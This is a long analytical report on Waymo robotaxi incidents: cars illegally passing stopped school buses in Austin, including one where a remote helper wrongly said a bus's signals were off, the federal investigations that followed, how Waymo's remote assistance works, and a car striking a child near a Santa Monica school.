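Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, puts more weight on how unpredictable the scene around a school bus is. Children don't always cross when they should, and she told The Verge that drivers have to make a "judgment call between different things that you're supposed to do". She thinks Waymo's cars have trouble around school buses because all drivers do.

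That explains why school bus stops are dangerous better than it explains these violations. On 1 December the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, and the law required the car only to wait. Koopman seems right that the rule itself requires little judgment, but the hard part for the software may be determining that the rule applies.

### The violation of 19 December

On 19 December, a bus was waiting in Austin with its stop arm out, and a child was about to cross the street to board it. A Waymo car drove past through what Blad calls "an opposing lane of traffic", which could mean that the car was coming the other way or that it had pulled out around the bus. Either way, it drove through the part of the road that the child was going to cross.

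The Verge dates what appears to be the same incident to 19 January, but the district's list has no violation on that day, which was a public holiday.

If the parking lot session took place only days earlier, this violation is weak evidence of whether the data was useful, because engineers would first have had to process the recordings, change the software and test it. Waymo now had a recent violation on video and was still collecting data on the signals its cars had to obey, yet it kept driving during school bus hours when classes resumed in January.

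### The NTSB steps in

The NTSB opened its Austin investigation on 23 January, eleven days after a remote helper wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The agency said it would send investigators to Austin to gather information on "a series of incidents", according to School Bus Fleet. Peña called the investigation an opportunity to give the NTSB "transparent insights into our safety-first approach", Claims Journal (2026) reported.

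The investigation covers every aspect of the 12 January incident and similar incidents involving Austin ISD's buses. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology regulation at the Brookings Institution, told Blad that he expected the kind of detail found in plane crash investigations, including speed, visibility and the vehicle's capabilities. Because the investigation includes violations from before and after the November update, investigators can compare how the cars behaved with each version of the software.

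The NTSB's stated scope doesn't include Atlanta, whereas NHTSA's investigation covers Waymo's fifth-generation system wherever it operates. The NTSB hasn't explained why it chose Austin, but the district's camera footage gives investigators a record of the cars' behaviour that Waymo doesn't control.

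## 12 January 2026: the school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 on a Monday morning, a westbound Austin ISD bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the speed limit was 35 mph. The bus had several outside cameras, and the NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next.

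The street has two through lanes in each direction, with a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic in the middle. An empty Waymo car was heading east in the left through lane. It approached the bus from the front, with the turn lane and one westbound lane between them. A child coming from the south side of the street would have had to cross the Waymo car's lane to reach the bus.

The events ran roughly as follows:

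1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus, heading east in the right-hand lane.
5. The helper, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same.

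Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The actual order of steps 2 and 3 may not match the list, because the NTSB puts both after the Waymo car stopped but doesn't say which came first. Only the fourth vehicle clearly passed after the question and before the answer.

The Waymo car at first waited, as the law requires, while four other vehicles went by. The driver behind it may have stopped only because the Waymo car was blocking the lane, or may have thought the bus had finished loading when the Waymo car drove off.

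The incident happened during the morning hours when Austin ISD had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road. Waymo had not agreed to this in November, so the car was still driving at that time.

### Did the NTSB blame human error?

Two days after the NTSB published these facts, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported them in *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline overstates the findings, as the article itself states that the agency has yet to determine the probable cause.

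The headline has some basis. The NTSB states as fact that the helper answered "No" and that the stop arms were still out when the car passed, so the answer was wrong. But it says only that the car "then resumed travel". The answer very probably caused the car to proceed, though the NTSB hasn't yet said so.

Even if it did, "human error" would be an incomplete explanation, because people who answer questions all day will get some of them wrong. If Waymo's cars sent this question during 100 school bus encounters a week and the helpers were right 99% of the time, about one car a week would get a wrong answer. A company that designs such a system has to decide what the car does after a wrong answer.

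A poor picture or a confusing screen may also cause a helper's mistake. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that Aurora, a driverless truck company, investigates how its remote helpers' errors occur and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied to Markey on 17 February that Waymo instantly decertifies helpers for mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. Retraining the person in Novi would do little to prevent another mistake if the next helper got the same poor picture.

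Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that other vehicles passing the bus "prompted" the Waymo car to send its question. This is plausible, because driving software has to predict what others will do and could treat several cars passing a bus as evidence that the bus isn't loading children. But the NTSB doesn't make this connection, and under its account the car could have sent the question before anyone passed.

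If Reuters is right, the car became less certain of a correct decision after other drivers broke the law. Austin's drivers pass school buses illegally thousands of times a year, so Waymo's cars would often encounter the same misleading evidence. Waymo's logs should show when the car sent the question and what had changed just before.

### Why the recall remedy need not have prevented it

The fault behind the December recall was that the car could rank getting out of the way of a bus or other priority vehicle above staying stopped. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the remedy changed that ranking.

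That remedy works only if the system correctly determines that the bus's signals are on. In simplified form, under the new rule, the car stays stopped while the signals are on, even if it seems to be in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the helper wrongly said that the signals were off. If the software accepted that answer, the rule no longer applied, and the car could proceed like any other car in a through lane.

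A driver who has learned never to creep forward at a red light may still drive through one if a passenger insists it's green.

The recalled fault also fits the scene badly, because the Waymo car wasn't blocking the bus. It was two lanes away and facing the other way. The software could still have miscalculated or reacted to some other priority vehicle, but the question and answer are a much simpler explanation.

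The software fix may therefore have worked as described without preventing this violation. That only partly defends Waymo, because the November update also included unspecified "other enhancements" for school buses, and Austin ISD had asked for cars that obey the law, whatever the reason for each failure. It's possible that stopping to ask a helper was one of those enhancements, which would mean Waymo had added a safeguard that could itself fail, but nothing in the filing confirms this.

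Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. A bus camera would record a car stopping, waiting and then driving past whether the software had ranked its goals badly or a remote helper had given a wrong answer. Helpers may therefore have played a part in some of the other Austin violations too. NHTSA can check this because in December it demanded video of any remote assistance for each incident.

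NHTSA's recall query, opened in November 2026, also allows for more than one cause. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### What the helper saw

The NTSB doesn't say whether the helper's screen showed live video, a short clip or a still image, or whether it showed the bus from one camera or several.

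A still image could show flashing lamps as dark if it was captured between flashes. The timing wouldn't hide the stop arms, which swing out at right angles to the bus and so would have faced a car coming from the front. The three vehicles in the westbound lane drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they might have hidden the arms, but only briefly.

Sun glare is another possible explanation. The sun rises at about 7:30 in Austin in mid-January, so at 7:55 it was low in a clear sky, and the car was facing east. The car's forward cameras may have captured the shaded front of the bus against a bright background. The NTSB doesn't mention glare, but Waymo's recordings should show whether it contributed.

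Senator Edward J. Markey had written to seven companies about their remote helpers. His office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), raises two other possible explanations, that the helper had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. Markey's staff found that the Waymo helpers without US licences were the ones overseas, and this one was in Michigan.

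McNamara gave a typical one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres. Even a much longer delay would be an unlikely explanation. The bus's signals were on when the car stopped and its arms were still out when the car left, so a delayed picture would also have shown an active bus, unless it dated from before the signals came on.

The NTSB gives no times after 7:55, so the helper's response time is also unknown. McNamara says Waymo's helpers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the company measures them on both correctness and handling time. If the Novi helper answered in two seconds, investigators might ask whether Waymo encourages helpers to hurry. An answer that took half a minute would suggest that the helper had studied the picture and still couldn't read it.

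### Whether a "No" is enough to release the car

The other large gap is the software's own estimate. The car stopped for the bus, so the system had presumably detected a reason to stop. It then sent a query about the signals, which suggests that its estimate of them was uncertain.

Waymo's letter to Markey weakens that inference. McNamara wrote that a car may request help as an extra check even when it could proceed with confidence, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a helper replies. Either the software hadn't resolved this question when the answer arrived, or it had reached its own conclusion and the answer overrode it. Investigators need to know which happened because the two problems would need different repairs.

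Suppose again that helpers are right 99% of the time, whether the signals are on or off, and that the software combines their answers with its own estimate using the rules of probability. If the software had initially put the chance that the signals were on at 60%, a "No" from the helper would reduce it to about 1.5%, and driving on would seem reasonable. If the initial estimate had been 99%, the same answer would reduce it only to 50%, and a car programmed with any caution should have stayed stopped.

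In the 60% case, Waymo would mainly need to improve how its cars recognise signals, since the software should be more certain about a flashing bus in daylight. In the 99% case, the software would have followed the helper's answer despite good evidence against it, so Waymo would need to change how much weight the software gives those answers. Waymo's software may not combine the evidence like this, though. It might treat the helper's answer as final, in which case a single mistaken click could let a car proceed no matter how clearly its cameras showed the stop arms.

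Waymo says its system can reject a helper's suggestions. Markey's staff think the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and they ask why the car followed unsafe guidance. They have a point, but McNamara claims more specifically that the system rejects unsafe *paths*. When a helper suggests a route around an obstacle, the car can check the route against its sensors and wait if a cyclist is coming. The Novi helper gave information about the bus's signals, which the car could check only against the same perception that had prompted the question.

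The path may well have been clear. Driving past a stopped school bus is illegal even when the road ahead is empty, because a child may step into it. A system that checks advice for the risk of an immediate collision could therefore accept this answer and still work as designed.

Waymo could make the car wait for a second helper to agree before passing anything that looks like a school bus. If each helper were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The actual rate would be higher, because two people looking at the same glare-filled picture wouldn't make independent errors. The car could also wait until the bus drove away. It had no passengers on 12 January, so waiting would have been a minor inconvenience for Waymo.

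### Two days later, and how each side responded

The district reported another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB describes it in one sentence, which identifies the bus as a 2023 model made by International but omits the place, the time of day, and whether the Waymo car stopped first or contacted a helper. Children on such a route may need more time or assistance to board, which makes it more important that traffic waits.

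The bus on East Oltorf Street was a 2025 Thomas Built, so an oddity in one manufacturer's lights is unlikely to explain both incidents. But there is too little information to say whether the incidents had the same cause.

Austin ISD issued a statement the same day that mentioned the violation from two days earlier but no new one, probably because staff had not yet reviewed the footage. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, and said it was exploring "any and all legal recourse", School Transportation News reported. After the NTSB published its findings, Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, still worried that a Waymo car might eventually hit a child at an Austin bus stop. None had, but he pointed to the collision in Santa Monica, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

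Waymo's public response dealt mostly with its software. In his statement of 23 January, quoted in Education Week, Mauricio Peña said that the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its automated system, was "continuously improving". He didn't mention the helper. In March a spokesperson told the television station KXAN that Waymo appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain a "collaborative party" to the investigation, School Bus Fleet reported. The company also pointed to its tests with the district's buses. If the cars recognized the buses' lights better, they would send helpers fewer questions and get fewer wrong answers, but this wouldn't change how a car responds to a wrong answer.

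Markey had asked Waymo on 3 February to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. McNamara declined, saying such records were confidential business information. The East Oltorf Street incident may not have fit any of those categories, since the car hit nothing and no child is known to have been in its path. McNamara's letter doesn't mention it, although the NTSB had by then been investigating Waymo for more than three weeks.

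## How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a blog post that compares remote assistance to phoning a friend, is still the fullest public account of how a Waymo car and a remote helper communicate. Ryan McNamara's letter to Senator Markey in February 2026 added a good deal about who the helpers are. Both accounts come from the company, and neither mentions school buses.

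### From question to answer

The car sends a request for help when its driving software encounters something ambiguous, such as oddly placed traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. Nobody is monitoring the car at that point. The system passes the request to an available helper whom Waymo has certified for that type of request, according to McNamara.

The helper can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected nearby. The reply may simply identify which lane is closed by cones. The helper can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car has to let a truck through on a narrow, blocked street. The software normally avoids private driveways, so a helper guides the car to make more room than it would by itself.

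The car keeps sensing its surroundings while it waits, so the software may resolve the question before a helper replies. If a reply arrives, the software determines whether and how to use it, and the helper becomes available to other cars. If the car still can't get going, Waymo sends roadside staff to collect it.

Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean. A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

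If the helper who gave the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street could use these tools to watch and rewind live video, a single badly timed image shouldn't have led them to mistake flashing lamps for dark ones. But McNamara writes that different requests call for different tools, so helpers may see a simpler screen when answering a yes-or-no question.

The 3D picture could mislead a helper. If the software had missed the bus's signals, the picture would presumably have shown a bus without them, and the helper might have trusted it over the video. A helper who has already seen the software's interpretation is less useful as a check on it.

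### How remote driving differs

McNamara says Waymo has never used remote drivers, who steer and brake a car over a video link. Its closest equivalent is a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

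Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph, Tesla policy director Karen Steakley told Markey.

Signal delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. The median one-way delay for Waymo's overseas centres is about 250 milliseconds. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 13 feet in that time, so a remote driver would see the road from where the car was 13 feet earlier, and a command to brake would need more time to travel back.

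The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office says no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay hardly matters to a car that has already stopped, though a much longer one might. McNamara gave only median delays, although Markey had also asked for the worst case.

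### What Waymo told Congress

Senator Markey questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at *Hit the Road, Mac*, a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026. Peña confirmed that some of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines. Koopman quotes him in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* as saying that they "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that their information is "just one additional input".

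Koopman thinks Peña was dodging the question. He points out that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer, but the person pressing it is still driving.

Republicans also objected to the use of overseas staff. On 16 February Republican congressman Buddy Carter asked the transportation secretary to investigate foreign-based helpers, whom he called "remote vehicle operators", because of concerns about road safety and national security (Carter, 2026).

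Waymo replied to Markey the next day and published its main figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of Waymo's helpers work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan.

In his letter, McNamara treated the ratio of helpers to cars as confidential, though those numbers are enough for a rough estimate. He also declined to say how often the cars request help, as did the other six companies Markey asked. He argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the system's performance because the software resolves most of them before a helper answers.

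The published figures limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of labour a week, and Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time. The helpers can't spend more than about 106 seconds per trip on average, and they probably spend much less, since they also have idle time and requests that don't involve driving. This is consistent with cars that mostly drive themselves, but it doesn't rule out a request for help on every trip.

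Waymo requires its overseas helpers to hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, speak English at an upper-intermediate level and learn the road rules where the cars operate. All helpers need a clean five-year driving record and must pass drug, colour blindness and spatial recognition tests. They practise on recordings of real events, take a certification test for each type of request and recertify every six months.

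Markey's staff call the lack of US licences an unprecedented safety risk. But someone with a Michigan licence may not know the Texas school bus rule, and the question in Austin was about what the bus was doing rather than what the law required.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said he would introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for helpers' location, qualifications and signal delay. The reporting requirements look the most useful because they might show how often helpers give wrong answers. The standards don't address what a car does when a qualified helper in the United States gives it a wrong answer.

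In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme against an industry best practice and confirmed that Waymo followed it. The auditors spent several days at a helper site watching training and daily work. But McNamara's summary of the audit doesn't give an error rate, so it is little help in judging how reliable the helpers' answers are.

The best practice is also disputed. It comes from an industry consortium and treats helpers as people who give advice but do no safety-critical driving. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, strongly disagrees that helpers have no role in safety. A helper who decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus clearly has a role in safety.

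### A question with an expensive wrong answer

The prompt in Austin, "is this a school bus with active signals?", combines two questions. A helper could answer "No" because the vehicle isn't a school bus or because its signals are off. A hurried helper might answer "No" because the signals are hard to see. The software would receive the same answer in all three cases. Waymo hasn't said whether the helper could have answered "can't tell".

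A wrong "No" is also much more serious than a wrong "Yes". The car may drive through a place where children are crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily, perhaps for a minute.

If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay put unless the chance that the signals are on is below about one in 1,000. In the earlier example, a "No" from a helper who is right 99% of the time cut that chance from 60% to 1.5%, which is still 15 times too high. The "No" would justify moving only if the software had put the chance at about 9% or less before asking.

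The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, but with any large factor, one person's "No" should rarely be enough to release the car.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), a conference talk that uses the Austin case, lists what has to go right when a car needs help. The software must recognise a situation it can't handle, reduce the risk and call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled person must be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. The car on East Oltorf Street stopped and reached a helper, so the helper most likely misunderstood the scene, though a mistaken click would have produced the same result.

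Helpers join a scene partway through and need time to understand it, but Waymo keeps the exchanges short, partly to limit fatigue. If most of the buses they are asked about have their signals off, helpers may also come to expect the answer to be "No" when asked whether a bus's signals are active. Waymo could test for this by mixing recordings of buses with active signals into the live requests, much as airport security tests its screeners with images of weapons.

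In January 2024, well before the Austin incident, a Waymo car ran a red light because of an incorrect command from a remote operator, according to the company. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control and fell, but no injuries were reported. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, treats the two cases as the same kind of failure. They do look alike, and the earlier one should have prompted Waymo to ask which other stop signals a remote operator could mistakenly override.

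### What it would cost to keep the car still

The most direct safeguard would be a rule that the car cannot proceed on a remote assistant's answer while its sensors detect flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. This rule would have prevented the 12 January violation if the sensors had detected either one, but the NTSB has not yet said whether they did.

The car would need a way to proceed past a bus with its stop arm out, because the arm can jam and Texas law lets a driver proceed if the bus driver waves traffic through. Waymo could send these cases to the Event Response Team after a minute or two, since its members have more training and could take longer to answer.

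Stopped cars can also cause harm. A few days before the NTSB published its findings, a Waymo car got stuck and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Waymo's cars can also send more requests for help than the helpers can handle. This happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified at the February hearing, told senators in written answers that the cars contributed to gridlock and that a federal advisory committee had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*). Waymo said it had planned for individual signals failing but not for a wider outage,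 and that it was changing its approach.

Waiting for a school bus is a much milder case. The law already requires the traffic around the car to wait, so the car adds delay only if it misreads the signals or is slow to notice that they have turned off. An ambulance might still need to get past, but a rule for school buses could make an exception for emergency vehicles.

Adding a second helper would also take little staff time. Waymo reports thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 10,000 and each needed a second person for 30 seconds, the work would take about 83 hours a week, less than 1% of the total hours worked if 70 people are on duty around the clock. Even if all of it fell within the eight hours a day that Austin ISD considers school bus hours, Waymo would need only about two more people on duty during those hours. The second helper shouldn't see the first one's answer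 and should ideally look at the bus from a different camera.

This wouldn't work during a large outage, when helpers are already short of time, so the car should then wait by default. Interiano says Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if a helper never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over without a connection. But these measures are for when a helper doesn't respond, and the car in Austin received a wrong answer.

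### Whose mistake was it?

School Bus Fleet attributed the violation to human error, but McNamara writes that Waymo's software is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". On that account, the remote assistant supplied bad information, but the software decided to pass the bus.

Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, argues that remote assistants don't drive the car and compares them to air traffic controllers, because the car can refuse guidance that doesn't match what its sensors detect. That safeguard evidently works better when the guidance is about a blocked lane than when it is about a school bus's signals.

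Koopman argues that a helper in this position is, in practice, driving. He imagines a vehicle that follows a fixed route, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. A driver who mistakes red for green and hits somebody is responsible. Moving the driver to a remote office and replacing the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons doesn't change that.

Next, software takes over most of the driving and contacts the remote driver only when it can't tell whether a light is red or green. A remote driver who wrongly presses "go" still sends the vehicle through a red light. Finally, the company renames the driver an assistant and announces that the software makes all the decisions, but changes nothing technical. Koopman finds no step at which the person clearly stopped being a driver.

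The label affects which kind of lawsuit a victim can bring. If a person was driving carelessly, the victim can sue both that person and their employer for negligence. If only a machine was driving, the victim has to bring a product liability case, which Koopman says is more expensive and harder to win. He would hold helpers and their employers accountable only to the degree that they avoidably contributed to the harm.

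His argument is persuasive if the helper's answer nearly always makes the car move, as in the thought experiment. If Waymo's software often overrules its helpers, they are closer to advisers. Waymo could support its position by publishing how often the software overrules them, particularly when their answer would let a stopped car move.

Smith avoids the problem by treating the company as the driver. In his view, Waymo acts through both its software and its staff, so it is responsible for the mistakes of either. That seems the best rule for deciding who pays, because an injured child's family shouldn't have to prove whether the software or a staff member in Michigan misread the lights.

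When asked at the Senate hearing who would take liability for a crash caused by a software error, Tesla's witness said Tesla would and Waymo's Peña said "Likewise", according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). The question didn't cover a remote helper's error.

Engineers still need to know what to fix, and the interface may be part of the problem. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked how Waymo designs the helpers' interface and initiates changes to it. It also asked when the car requested help in each incident without a human supervisor on board. Those times, together with the video NHTSA demanded, would show how long the car waited for an answer. The interface documents could show when Waymo introduced the school bus question and whether anyone had tested how often people get it wrong.

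## 23 January 2026: the child struck in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, an empty Waymo car was driving away from Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica. It had just let a passenger out on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school, and had turned left onto 24th Street to head north. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

On the other side of 24th Street, five vehicles were queuing southbound at the stop sign at Pearl Street. Using video from a school surveillance camera and the Waymo car's cameras, the NTSB established that a 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved towards the front of that vehicle, then quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car had to pass the Suburban, a large SUV, before reaching the gap.

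The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit the girl near its front-right headlight, then kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl fell, then walked to the east curb. She reported minor injuries.

A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, where the helper in the Austin case was also based, called 911. The agent later directed the car to the curb farther up 24th Street, and it stayed there until the police arrived.

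The girl was crossing from the car's left to its right and had passed most of its front when it hit her. If she had been a fraction of a second further along, the car would probably have missed her. The queue probably hid her from the car's sensors until she reached the gap, because she got out on the far side of her vehicle and the Suburban was between her and the approaching car.

### The two speed limits

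The car hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. It was well under the limit at that point, but it would have been speeding if it had been going 17 mph a couple of seconds earlier.

At a steady 17 mph, a car covers about 25 feet per second, so 40 feet takes 1.6 seconds. The real interval was slightly longer because the car braked at the end.

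In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, an article on the local news site Santa Monica Next, Newton argues that the car was probably over the speed limit moments before the crash. The suspicion is reasonable, since 1.6 seconds is a short time. But the car had recently started from a standstill on Pearl Street, so it may still have been speeding up.

If the car left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and braked hard for about the last 12 feet before the impact, it had about 28 feet in which to gain 2 mph. That requires an acceleration of about 1.7 mph per second, a gentle rate at which a car would take 35 seconds to reach 60 mph, so the car could easily have obeyed both limits.

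The Waymo car could also have broken the lower limit of 15 mph. If each vehicle in the queue took up about 25 feet, the gap was roughly 100 feet from the stop sign, and about 60 feet of the street before the gap was in the 15 mph zone. A car accelerating from a stop at an ordinary 3 mph per second reaches 17 mph in about 70 feet. The Waymo car had those 60 feet plus the width of the intersection, which was enough room to reach 17 mph before the 15 mph zone ended.

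The NTSB hasn't published the car's speed inside that zone. The car's logs should settle the question.

### Was the SUV double-parked?

The first federal account of the collision, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the street differently. The document, which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, says the child ran "from behind a double parked SUV" towards the school, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

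Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes to Waymo the detail that the SUV was double-parked. The company may have said so when it contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash, but its public statement, the 28 January blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), instead mentions "a tall SUV" and a "stopped vehicle".

Waymo's formal crash report is closer to the NTSB's version. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), vehicles had stopped in the opposing lane and the SUV was in a travel lane. The NTSB's description is the best available because the agency had video from two sources and five more weeks to examine the evidence. NHTSA may still be right that other nearby vehicles were double-parked.

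A queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic that a robotaxi will pass on most trips, whereas a double-parked SUV sounds like an unusual obstruction for which its driver was partly to blame. Outside a school at drop-off time, some parents will let their children out while they wait in line. The software needs to allow for that even when every vehicle in the queue is where it should be.

The accounts also differ slightly on whether the girl was hurt. Police said first responders evaluated her with a parent present and reported no injuries, according to Axios. Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries, and the NTSB says the same. These accounts could all be accurate, since a child may feel sore only after first responders have left.

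### The impact speed

Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and argues from this that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. The crash report lists 6 mph, presumably at impact, but Waymo wrote that report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The Robot Report noted in January that Waymo hadn't released a video of the collision, which made the company's comparison with a human driver hard to verify.

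The NTSB's description fits a low impact speed. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about two feet to stop from 6 mph and about nine feet from 14 mph. The NTSB says the Waymo car came to rest "almost immediately" after hitting the girl, which sounds closer to two feet than nine. Her minor injuries also suggest a low speed, though people sometimes escape serious injury in faster collisions. Waymo's figure is plausible, and both agencies can check it against the car's data.

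Waymo also says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. The NTSB says that the car braked, but not when it detected her, how hard it braked or how long it took to respond.

### Did the NTSB clear Waymo?

Some coverage credited the NTSB with conclusions it hasn't reached. Newton's article says the federal report "concludes that a Waymo robotaxi did not behave recklessly" and that investigators found no evidence of speeding. It also says the NTSB determined that the system detected the child and braked heavily, and that the agency emphasised that the system had responded within its programmed capabilities.

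The text that the NTSB published on 3 March contains none of this. The agency didn't discuss the system's capabilities or assess whether the car drove recklessly. It gave one speed and two speed limits without saying whether the car was speeding. The NTSB says it is still investigating all aspects of the crash and intends to issue safety recommendations.

The article also seems to contradict itself. It opens by reporting that investigators found no evidence of speeding, then argues from the NTSB's facts that the car had probably been speeding. Someone who read only the opening would think Waymo had been cleared.

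The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* follows the NTSB's text much more closely. It adds that, according to preliminary information from the police, the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. That may matter in deciding who was legally at fault, but it does less to excuse the car's driving, because children often cross in the wrong place and speed limits near schools are low partly for that reason.

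### Was the car cautious enough?

In preliminary evaluation PE26001, NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to an elementary school during drop-off hours, with young pedestrians around. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit, and what Waymo did after the impact.

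This question is harder than the one about school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus with its signals on, so investigators can usually tell from video whether a car complied. But no sign on 24th Street specified how far below 25 mph the Waymo car should go when passing a line of vehicles outside a school.

Waymo's public defence is mostly that the car detected the girl as soon as she became visible and braked hard. NHTSA is asking about the seconds before she became visible. A system that predicts the movements only of people it has already detected won't slow down for a child hidden behind an SUV. It also has to treat a gap in a queue of cars near a school as a place where a child might appear.

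William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. He is right about the severity, but a speed limit is a maximum, and a careful driver who can't see between the vehicles in a school queue will often go slower.

Even a small reduction in speed would probably have mattered. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced that square by 253 (17² − 6²). Since 15² is only 225, a car that started braking from 15 mph at the same place and with the same force would have stopped before reaching the girl. Any starting speed below about 15.9 mph would have been low enough.

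This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and assumes steady braking. If both are roughly right, the car would have avoided the collision by keeping to the 15 mph limit for another 40 feet. The law didn't require it to, but the risk of a child running out doesn't change much at the sign where the 15 mph zone ends. It therefore makes sense that NHTSA decided to look at "neighboring areas" as well as school zones.

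Slowing down would also have delayed the car very little. Driving past 100 feet of queuing vehicles takes about four seconds at 17 mph and seven seconds at 10 mph. Those three extra seconds are reasonable near an elementary school at 8:30 a.m., though a robotaxi that crawled past every parked car in Los Angeles would hold up the traffic behind it. Based on the published facts, the car probably should have been going slower, even if it never broke a speed limit.

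### What NHTSA asked Waymo

NHTSA sent Waymo twelve requests for information. Waymo's reply is public, but its answers are withheld.

NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in each one, and whether its approach varies by location. If the car's map misplaced the boundary between the two zones, for example, the car might have sped up too early while its software calculated that it was within the limit. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children.

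The agency requested all video of the collision, from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the crash. As in the school bus investigation, it also asked for a reconstruction of the car's planned path and predictions, and for its speed and acceleration. Thirty seconds should easily cover the short drive up 24th Street, so the reply should show how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone. The predictions may show whether the software had allowed for a hidden pedestrian.

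Waymo also had to report how many times each of its cars had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. NHTSA could use these figures to estimate how often such collisions happen per trip through a school zone, though an estimate based on a single injury would be very rough.

One request covers whether Waymo grounded any cars or restricted where they could drive after the collision. Another covers related software changes, including any Waymo might make in the next 120 days. Waymo's blog post doesn't mention either, and says the event "demonstrates the critical value of our safety systems".

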